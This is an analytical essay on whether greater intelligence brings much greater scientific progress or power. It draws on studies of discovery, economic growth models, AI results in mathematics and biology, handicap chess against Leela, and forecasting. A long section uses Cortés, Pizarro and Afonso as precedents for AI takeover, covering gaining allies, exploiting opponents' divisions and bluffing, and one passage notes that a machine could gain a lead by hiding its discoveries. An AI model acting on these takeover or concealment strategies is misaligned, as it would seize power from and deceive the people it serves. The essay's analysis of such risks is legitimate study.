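*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of eminent life scientists who died early with those of similar scientists who were still alive. A draft of the study covers 452 deaths. It found that the dead scientists' collaborators published much less in the affected subfields, while researchers who had never worked with the dead scientists published 8.6% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. After about five years, their work had made up for the collaborators' decline.

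If a field stays as productive after losing a star, the star's further effect on its output must be small. The star may even have kept newcomers away, perhaps because the star's collaborators controlled grants and journals or because outsiders did not want to challenge a leading figure. But counts of papers and citations can't show whether the newcomers found what the star would have found. The researchers chose their stars by measures such as funding, citations and prizes, which reflect reputation as well as intelligence.

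### Two people, one discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out the theory of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will make the discovery.

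Lists like this are a poor guide to how often rivals are close behind. They leave out discoveries that only one person made, which makes rivals seem more common than they are. But people usually stop working on a problem once somebody publishes the answer, so the lists also leave out many rivals who would have succeeded a little later. Discoveries listed as the same can also differ considerably, as Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus did.

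The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous discovery is compatible with the importance of genius. In the papers of the physicist Lord Kelvin, he counted at least 32 discoveries that some 30 other scientists, between them, had also made. On this view, someone else could have made any one of these discoveries, but replacing all of Kelvin's work would have required many people.

A simple calculation shows how both things can be true. Suppose ten groups are looking for the same result. Each would need ten years on average if it worked alone, and its chance of success is the same every month. The first success then comes after an average of one year, and removing one group delays it by about six weeks. If one group were instead ten times as fast as each of the others, the first success would come after about six months on average, but without that group it would take 13 months.

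Seven months is a modest gain from such a large difference in ability, but it could add up over a series of discoveries that each build on the last. After 20 discoveries, the best group would be almost 12 years ahead, but only if it kept its results secret. If it published them, the other groups could start each new problem at the same time. A machine could similarly gain a large lead by hiding its discoveries, but would speed up everyone's science if it shared them.

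Some discoveries seem to have had no close rivals. It is often thought that physicists would have taken much longer to reach general relativity without Albert Einstein, although nobody can test this. The case is weaker for special relativity, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of its mathematics when Einstein published the theory in 1905.

### Von Neumann and the Manhattan Project

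Grace argues that even a very clever individual adds little compared with a whole society, and gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, and she notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, famous for his intelligence, "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She thinks certain people may have halved the work needed, but that they were probably better known for running things than for doing the science.

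Von Neumann made an important contribution in 1943, when he helped convince the project's leaders that explosives could squeeze plutonium hard enough to set off a nuclear explosion. The next year, physicists found that plutonium from the project's reactors would not work in the simpler design they had planned. Without the new method, the enormous plants that made plutonium would have produced no usable bomb. In this case, a few people's ideas may have affected whether the work succeeded, not just how fast it went.

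More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, and better thinking about plant design might have reduced that cost. Gaseous diffusion, one of the main wartime methods of enriching uranium, uses roughly 50 times as much electricity as a modern centrifuge. Project engineers tried centrifuges but abandoned them because the machines kept failing. A workable design took another decade of engineering, much of it spent building and testing machines, so it's hard to say how much sooner a more intelligent designer could have finished one.

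### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The number of researchers has grown enormously over the past century, but scientific progress has not sped up in proportion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

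The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind this steady growth increased 18-fold, so research productivity fell to one eighteenth of its earlier level. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine, and across the American economy it halved about every 13 years.

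These figures measure percentage growth. A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a doubling in 2014 added more than a billion, so each researcher was adding far more in absolute terms. Percentage growth is still the right measure for judging whether technology will keep growing exponentially.

As part of his case against the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. He cites the chip figures and a fall in the number of new American drugs per billion dollars of research, from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems, not from whoever is trying to solve them.

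He makes an exception for the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute anything new, because machines are good at holding large amounts of knowledge. Other causes may also be unrelated to how hard the ideas are. Regulators demand more evidence for new drugs than they did in the 1950s, and a new drug has to compete with older ones that already work.

The data also come from industries that hired more people of broadly similar ability. They are strong evidence that adding such people brings diminishing returns, but they provide little evidence about the effect of adding much more intelligent people or machines, which may make discoveries that a hundred ordinary researchers would miss.

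Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that economic growth could accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Their work came out before Thorstad's article, so it isn't a reply to him, but it answers a similar objection. In the standard models they discuss, the growth rate of technology is roughly

R / Aᵇ

where R is the amount of research, A is the level of technology and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues' figures for the American economy suggest that b is about 3. When technology doubles, it then takes 2³, or eight, times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. The number of human researchers can't increase eightfold again and again, so growth eventually slows.

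Machine workers are different, because an economy can use its output to build more of them. In a simplified model, each machine worker produces more as technology improves, and society spends a fixed share of output on building machines. Suppose the number of machine workers grows by 20% a year when A is 1 and 40% a year when A is 2, and a fixed share of them do research. With b at 3, growth settles into a pattern where technology improves by about 5% a year when A is 1 and 10% a year when A is 2. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but the number of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty does.

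The calculation requires machines that can do nearly all human work, including building factories and running experiments, and that people can make in large numbers. The machines need not be more intelligent than a person. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is not justified. If they are right, machines could transform the world mainly through their numbers, which would not show that greater intelligence brings much greater power.

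### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more researchers would achieve if they were cleverer but everything else stayed the same. Economists ask a similar question about labor when they estimate how much more a farm would produce with one more worker but the same land and tools. A laboratory with no spare equipment may gain little from another idea, just as an air force with no spare planes gains nothing from another pilot.

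He lists five things that may limit what additional intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and people take time to answer questions.
- Some problems lack data. Theoretical physicists have many ideas about particles but few measurements with which to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, however clever the forecaster.
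- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change can block a good plan.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei thinks these limits are strongest in the short run, because over time an intelligent system could design faster experiments, build better instruments or persuade people to change the rules. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. A tenfold speedup is far from unlimited, but it would still be one of the largest changes in the history of medicine.

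Part of Amodei's evidence is that a small number of discoveries have driven much of the progress in biology, and that the same people often make several of them. He also points to CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists now use to edit genes. Researchers first noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not turn the system into an editing tool until 2012. He takes delays like this as a sign that more talent would have helped.

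The history of CRISPR also fits the other explanations. Researchers first showed that it protects bacteria from viruses in 2007, and first described one of the RNA molecules it needs in 2011. A year later, two groups independently showed that it could cut chosen pieces of DNA. Researchers spent much of the 25-year delay finding out how the system worked, and they used the last pieces of knowledge almost as soon as they had them. Cleverer biologists might have chosen the right experiments earlier, but they would still have had to do them.

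### A model of better guesses

How much time could a researcher save by choosing the right experiments? Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a simple mathematical model. A researcher faces a pool of possible ideas, of which a share r are productive, and tests them one at a time. The researcher's skill at selection is β, a number between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best idea in the pool. Otherwise, the researcher picks at random and has a chance r of finding a productive idea. The overall chance of a good pick is therefore

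β + (1 − β)r

If one idea in ten is productive, a researcher with a skill of 0.9 picks a productive idea 91% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The more skilled researcher therefore finds productive ideas about 4.8 times as fast. If each test takes a month, the average wait for a productive idea is about 5.3 months for the less skilled researcher and 1.1 months for the more skilled one. Even a perfect researcher would have to wait one month for the test.

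| Share of ideas that are productive | Good picks at skill 0.1 | Good picks at skill 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1% | 90.0% | 8.9 times |

The advantage never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9, however rare good ideas become. Luuk also ran simulations in which some ideas could be tested only after others had succeeded. The speedups for these two skill levels ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

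Skill matters most where good ideas are rare, because anyone can find one where they are common. But a rare good idea may also take a long time to test, so a researcher can have a large advantage over others and still make slow progress.

The limit of 9 depends only on the two skill levels being compared. If the weaker researcher has a skill of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit is 90. The model also assumes that the weaker researcher picks the best idea a fixed share of the time, however hard it is to find. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ possible drug-like molecules. If only one of them worked, a chemist with a skill of 0.1 would still pick it at least one time in ten in the model. Real chemists presumably do worse as the problem gets harder. If the weaker researcher guessed at random (β = 0), the advantage with one productive idea in 1,000 would be about 900.

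Luuk also fixes the time each test takes, the ideas in the pool and the number of tests that can run at once, but a cleverer researcher might improve all three. A drug that works twice as well, for example, needs only about a quarter as many patients in a trial to show that it works. If the researcher in the earlier example also halved the time each test took, the total advantage would rise from 4.8 to 9.6, above the supposed limit.

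Some delays would remain, because parallel tests don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The model is most useful for showing that a cleverer mind saves time in two separate ways, by needing fewer tests and by making each test faster, though it quantifies only the first. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, which is how people make most discoveries in mathematics.

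### Mathematics and biology done by machines

Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory. If they write it in a formal language such as Lean, an ordinary computer program can check every step. A correct proof from an AI system can therefore quickly become reliable knowledge.

In January 2026, people used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, to produce a proof for problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, so anyone could check it by computer. People still had to decide what the question meant, because the original wording allowed a trivial answer that Erdős can't have intended. The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous but noted that earlier papers contained similar results. He also warned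 that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved were among the easier ones, which few people had tried.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a test of ten questions from their own research. They had kept the answers private so that AI systems could not find them in print. Google DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia had solved six, according to most of the experts who assessed its answers, though they disagreed about one. OpenAI at first thought six of its own system's answers were probably right, but withdrew one after mathematicians examined it. Experts may need days to find the mistake in a plausible proof if nobody has written the proof in Lean. AI systems have become better at mathematics since then, so these results are a minimum for what they can do now.

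In biology, an AI system's ideas still need to be tested by experiment. In 2025 Google reported that its "AI co-scientist" had taken two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same answer and had not yet published it. Their experiments, in which the system played no part, provided an independent check on its suggestion. However, the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained an important clue.

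In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system that chose its own experiments. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robotic laboratory tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making one test protein was 40% below the previous best. The companies reported this result themselves. An independent laboratory could check it by making the protein with the same mixture.

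Confirming the lower cost would not show how much of the reduction was due to the model's intelligence. When robots can test thousands of mixtures at once, even a system that guesses poorly may find a good one. A fair comparison would give the same robots and the same number of rounds to human biologists, or to a much simpler search program. The experiment was also quick because each reaction takes hours. If an AI system proposed a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, it might take years to see whether patients declined more slowly, unless the system also found an early sign of improvement that doctors could measure.

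## Spanish and Portuguese conquests in the sixteenth century

Past conquests are closer than scientific discoveries to the situation of a machine trying to gain power over people, because conquerors also faced opponents who could anticipate their plans and resist. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later founded the AI Futures Project, discusses three commanders who defeated far larger societies: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. He argues that their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not much better. If so, an AI system might also be able to take over without overwhelming superiority.

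Kokotajlo was answering the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later forum essay that uses the same comparison, concludes that a marginal advantage can be enough for an AI that has allies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also uses it, suggesting that if only one country had superintelligent AI, it could overpower its rivals as completely as the Spaniards overpowered the Aztecs. That paper treats the Spanish advantage as enormous, while Kokotajlo treats it as modest. Both can be right only if an advantage that looked modest had enormous effects.

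### The three conquests

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, fewer than 20 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, was one of the largest cities in the world. Cortés could negotiate because an enslaved woman called Malintzin spoke both the Aztecs' language and Maya, which one of the Spaniards had learned after being shipwrecked. He fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and then made them his most important allies. In November the emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the capital. By his own account, Cortés soon took him hostage.

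Cortés had sailed without permission, so in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited most of his men. Meanwhile, the Spaniards left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned, but he and his men soon fled by night with heavy losses, and the Tlaxcalans took them in. Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. In May 1521 Cortés came back with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small warships built for the lake and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies. The city fell in August.

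Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir a few years earlier, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca and brought several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them and captured him. Atahualpa kept giving orders as a prisoner until Pizarro executed him in 1533. The Spaniards then ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

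Afonso wanted to control the key ports for trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He took Goa, in India, in 1510, lost it within months and retook it the same year. He captured Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, in 1511 and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Kokotajlo says that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year, so merchants could still reach the Red Sea without Portuguese permission.

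Much of the detail about Mexico comes from the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish writers presented the invasion as a just war. They also had reason to exaggerate their control. The historian Matthew Restall argued in 2018 that Moctezuma remained in charge for most of the months when Cortés claimed to be ruling through him.

### Weapons and experience

These events could have happened without the Spaniards or the Portuguese being more intelligent than the people they fought. Kokotajlo doesn't think they were more intelligent because, he says, it would be too great a coincidence for one small region to produce so many exceptional commanders at once.

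Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons are enough to explain the victories either. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier campaigns.

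There is good evidence that experience mattered. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for more than two decades before Cortés sailed. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall shows that finding interpreters, recruiting local allies and seizing a ruler were standard Spanish practice, not inventions of Cortés. After publishing his essay, Kokotajlo recorded some predictions in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* and checked them against William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories. He reports that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before going to Peru, while the Incas had no idea what had happened in Mexico. Pizarro could therefore copy a successful method that was new to the Incas. This is an example of cumulative culture, and a man of ordinary intelligence could have used the same method.

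But Kokotajlo probably understates how much the weapons mattered. A commenter on *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* quotes the military historian Bret Devereaux, who says that military technology in the Americas was thousands of years behind that of the Old World. Devereaux argues that horses, steel or disciplined formations would each probably have given almost any large Old World society an overwhelming advantage, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same strengths if it could have crossed the Atlantic.

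Guns mattered less than people often assume. According to the World History Encyclopedia, armies in the Americas used very few cannons because cannons were heavy and expensive and gunpowder was scarce. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked horses first in importance, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and thought the warships on the lake might have been necessary for victory. The steel armour did not make the Spaniards invulnerable, and many exchanged it for Aztec quilted cotton.

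The defenders also learned. The Aztecs fixed captured swords to poles for use against horses and drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the warships. Manco's soldiers rolled boulders onto Spanish columns in narrow valleys. We would expect this if the defenders had at first lacked knowledge of Spanish methods rather than the ability to understand them.

Kokotajlo suggests Japan as a contrast. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government before an American fleet under Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Japan's rulers kept their distance from Perry, and the country modernised without losing its independence. But Perry had come for trade, not conquest, so the case is only weak evidence that being well informed protected Japan.

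### Disease

Matthew Barnett objected in the forum discussion that the American empires fell mainly because of disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and other infections that had never reached the Americas. Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and that people there had immunity to the same diseases.

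Kokotajlo replied that tropical diseases may have kept Europeans out of Africa, in which case their failure there is no evidence against their military advantage. He also pointed out that disease did not help Afonso. Barnett answered that Afonso captured trading ports, not civilisations. That somewhat understates his capture of Malacca, an independent state with far more people than Afonso had soldiers. But holding a port is much easier than governing an empire, especially for a power whose warships local fleets could rarely beat. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that the Portuguese lasted in Asia partly because the great land powers cared little about the sea. Afonso's victories show that a small force can seize valuable places without help from disease, but not that it can take over a whole society.

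Kokotajlo's main reply is that if the conquistadors defeated societies 10,000 times the size of their own forces, and disease had already removed 90% of those societies' strength, they still defeated opponents 1,000 times their size. But Barnett thinks an epidemic that kills 90% of a society's people reduces its strength by much more than 90%, because the society also loses its chain of command and may stop functioning.

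Kokotajlo answers that the first epidemics killed closer to half the population. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and he predicted that historians would not find small bands of outsiders taking over kingdoms as a result. The comparison is useful, but Europe faced no invaders with immunity and unfamiliar weapons at the time.

The timing in Mexico partly supports him. Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans and entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived. Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott's account that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months by then, and that he would have had at least a 10% chance, and possibly more than 50%, of winning without the disease. If Restall is right about Moctezuma, however, Cortés had much less control than that. The Aztecs had also driven Cortés out of the city before the epidemic, and he captured it only afterwards.

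The disease killed Tlaxcalans too, so it may not have changed the balance between the two armies much. It probably mattered more in the following decades. The indigenous population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80% or more over the century, which left the Spaniards' former allies with fewer and fewer people to resist Spanish power. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos and disruption", then withdrew the qualification after reading three histories. He was probably right that disease wasn't the whole explanation, but both empires were in serious disorder when they fell, so the qualification still seems reasonable.

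### Whose victory was it?

About 99% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan was indigenous, by Kokotajlo's figures. Restall and other historians object to accounts that downplay these allies. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to want the empire destroyed. The anthropologist Ross Hassig argues that the Spaniards could break through Aztec formations, which let the much more numerous allied warriors exploit the gaps. If neither group could have won alone, we can't say what share of the victory was due to the Spaniards.

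In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo makes the allies central to his argument. He describes a takeover as a process of convincing people to obey you. A small force wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next, so it never has to defeat everyone at once. A commenter adds that the size of the final conquest may then depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the original advantage.

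Suppose a force of 500 doubles after every success, has an 80% chance of success at each step, and is destroyed by a single failure. It would reach 128,000 after eight successes, but would have only about a 17% chance of getting that far. If better judgement raised the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 43%. A modest advantage can therefore make a large difference over a long campaign, provided that each success brings in more allies.

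Neither Cortés nor Pizarro ever had more power than everyone else combined, which is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need that much. But the outcome also depended on what other people wanted. If the Aztecs' enemies had not been willing to fight, Cortés would have had about a thousand men outside a fortified city.

Other critics say that "conquest" is the wrong word, because the Spaniards at first left many local rulers in place and directly controlled few people. Kokotajlo replies in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* that a society has lost once it no longer has a realistic chance of removing the invaders, even if the worst consequences come much later. This is a sensible test for directed control, but by it the conquest of Peru came later than the ambush at Cajamarca, since Manco came close to retaking Cuzco four years after the ambush.

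### Expeditions that failed

A list of famous conquerors exaggerates the chance of success, because people rarely remember the expeditions that achieved nothing. Kokotajlo replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation "or something".

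Several of those parties fought and lost.

| Leader | Place and date | Approximate force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba | Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | Maya warriors killed about half of them |
| Juan Ponce de León | Florida, 1521 | 200 | The Calusa drove them off, and he died of his wound |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Florida, 1528 | 300 marched inland | Four survived |
| Hernando de Soto | Florida to the Mississippi, 1539–43 | 600 | About half survived, without founding a colony |

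In Florida, Narváez lost contact with his ships, and his men ate their horses and tried to escape along the coast in home-made boats. Like the explorers who starved in Australia, they did not know how to live off the land. Cortés had already defeated Narváez in Mexico, which suggests that Narváez may simply have been a poor commander.

That explanation is less convincing for De Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He took more than three times as many men to North America as Pizarro had taken to Peru, with over 200 horses, and he used the same method of seizing local rulers. But the method worked best where many people already obeyed one ruler. Each chief De Soto met ruled only a limited area, so capturing one did not give him control of the next. The Maya were also divided among many small states, and the last held out until 1697.

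Portugal suffered a much larger defeat in 1578, when King Sebastian invaded Morocco with some 17,000 or more soldiers, modern weapons and the support of a deposed Moroccan sultan. The Moroccans had a bigger army, excellent cavalry and guns of their own. At the battle of Alcácer Quibir they killed Sebastian and killed or captured nearly all his men. Two years later the king of Spain took the Portuguese throne.

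These failures don't show that Cortés and Pizarro were merely lucky. The two largest American empires each fell to the first serious invasion, which would be surprising if the odds had been very poor. But two successes are a small sample, and they are not independent, because Pizarro learned from Cortés.

### What could thinking have supplied?

Kokotajlo suggests that an intelligent machine without any experience of conquest might get the same benefits from its intelligence. Whether this is possible depends on the benefit.

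| Advantage | Could a more intelligent agent get it by thinking? |
|---|---|
| Immunity to smallpox | No. Europeans got it from earlier infections |
| Horses, steel and ships | It could improve designs, but would still need animals, metal and workers |
| Knowledge of earlier conquests | Partly, by reading about them or by predicting how people would react |
| Divisions among opponents | It could find and exploit them more easily than it could create them |
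| The apparent backing of a powerful state | It could bluff, as Cortés did, but real ships made his bluff believable |

Experience is the easiest of these advantages for a machine to replace, since a machine trained on the written record starts with every published account of Cortés and Pizarro. But its opponents can read the same accounts. Atahualpa had never heard of Moctezuma, while a modern government knows the danger of letting armed strangers get close to a ruler. A machine could gain a similar advantage only from methods its opponents had not thought of. That leaves open the question these conquests were supposed to help answer, which is whether greater intelligence would reliably produce such methods.

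Kokotajlo adds that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion that small forces can defeat large societies is even stronger, because they won without it. That is true, but if weapons, disease and local wars explain the victories, then the victories are not evidence that intelligence brings power. They still show how quickly power can change hands.

The best evidence that good planning mattered is probably Cortés's attack on Narváez. Both sides were Spanish and had the same kinds of weapons, the same immunity to disease and similar backgrounds. Cortés had perhaps a third as many men. He sent agents to bribe some of Narváez's followers with gold, then attacked at night in the rain and captured Narváez within hours. However, nobody measured either man's intelligence, and Cortés relied on gold he already had from Moctezuma as well as on a better plan.

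## Games, forecasting and persuasion

Skill in games, forecasting and persuasion can be measured, whereas nobody measured how much better a commander Cortés was than Narváez. Chess players have ratings, forecasters have records of past predictions, and researchers can ask people what they think of a policy before and after someone argues for it. These tasks let us see how much an advantage in skill affects results and where further improvement stops helping.

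### Headroom

A computer can't beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, because either player can force a draw. The game has no *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Grace points out that a machine can vastly outperform people only at tasks with plenty of headroom.

Grace describes several kinds of task where there is little room to improve on human performance. People may already be close to a known limit, as they are at solving a Rubik's cube reliably. They may also have already gained most of the possible value. Grace suggests that forks are 95% as good as they can be, so a machine that improved them twice as fast as human designers could not make them more than about 5% better. Other tasks quickly become too hard for anyone, and she doubts that AI will predict the weather much further ahead than people do.

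Grace expects more headroom where people use inefficient methods. People can keep only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would far outdo them. She says she thinks about macroeconomics using her intuitions about water, and a mind with better tools might go much further. She also expects more headroom in tasks where working twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up most of the time.

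Contests are a mixed case because a player can always gain by getting further ahead of the opponent, but the prize doesn't grow, as with the rival lawyers. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter leave a lot of room for better performance, but she regards this as an open question.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

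expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. Another 400 points raise it only to 0.99, because nobody can score more than 1. The best chess programs are now so far ahead of people that their results against us hardly change when they improve.

Handicap games again leave room for better play to improve results. If a chess program starts without a rook and still wins, we learn roughly how much material its better play can make up for. Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network program, has versions that play handicap games on the website Lichess.

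In November 2025, players in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without a rook. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71% of the points. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating about 155 points above the opponents' average of 2166. Leela without a rook therefore performed like a person rated about 2321 with all their pieces, which is master strength. For decades, most players would have expected a master with an extra rook to beat anyone.

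Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela, estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. The second estimate is less certain, because Leela played only two games without a knight in Jerusalem, winning both.

Leela does much better in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Playing without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost one match 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and another 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook.

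In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could win a series of blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat Leela overall, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Players took more than 70 moves on average to win a game, partly because Leela kept the position closed so that they could not easily use their extra material.

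Extra thinking time helps people a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports an earlier match in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang had an extra knight. He drew four and lost six of the ten games played with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. In the other four games, he won one and drew three. From games Leela played without a rook, Kaufman estimates that the difference between blitz and slow chess (5 minutes versus 2 hours per player over a 60-move game) is worth about 600 rating points to a strong player facing Leela. Between otherwise even players, the side with a 600-point advantage would be expected to score 97%.

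Skill can make up for missing material only because people make mistakes. A player with an extra rook who made no mistakes would always win, however well Leela played. Leela therefore has to choose moves that people find difficult, even when other moves would be better against a perfect opponent. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with Rock-Paper-Scissors, where choosing each option at random a third of the time protects a player against any opponent but doesn't exploit one who plays rock too often.

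Because Leela's advantage depends on its opponents' mistakes, a tool can cancel it. A beginner with an extra rook and a free chess program on a phone would almost certainly beat Leela, which is why the organisers in Jerusalem took care to rule out cheating. These results are evidence that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a large disadvantage in resources, but only against people who have to rely on their own thinking.

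These results are also evidence about one narrow skill. Leela can only play chess, and its developers trained networks specifically for some of these handicaps.

### How chaos limits forecasts

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. If e is the initial error and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast remains useful for

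t = 2 × log₂(E / e) days

Measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, and measuring it a hundred times more precisely extends it by 13.3 days. To gain a month, the forecaster would have to reduce the initial error by a factor of about 33,000.

A more intelligent forecaster could improve the model and remove errors that don't come from measurement. But once the model is good, extending the forecast by another day gets harder each time.

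Elections and wars don't follow equations as well known as those for the weather, but unpredictability limits forecasts of them too. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p given everything anyone could know, and a forecaster gives it probability f, the expected score is

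p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster's skill. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% would score 0.22.

That small difference can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a betting market sells a contract for 60p that pays £1 if the event happens. The perfect forecaster knows that the contract is worth 70p on average, so she makes an average profit of 17% on each one, for as long as other people keep selling at 60p. As in other contests, a forecaster close to the limit of accuracy can therefore still gain by being slightly better than her opponents.

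### AI systems and expert forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people who do exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments over several years. AI systems have recently come close to matching them, and the evidence on whether they have caught up is mixed.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for people and AI systems. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that the best AI system rose from 25th place in one cup in 2025 to 8th of 549 contestants in the next. An engineer at Metaculus warned that the later cup had only 60 questions.

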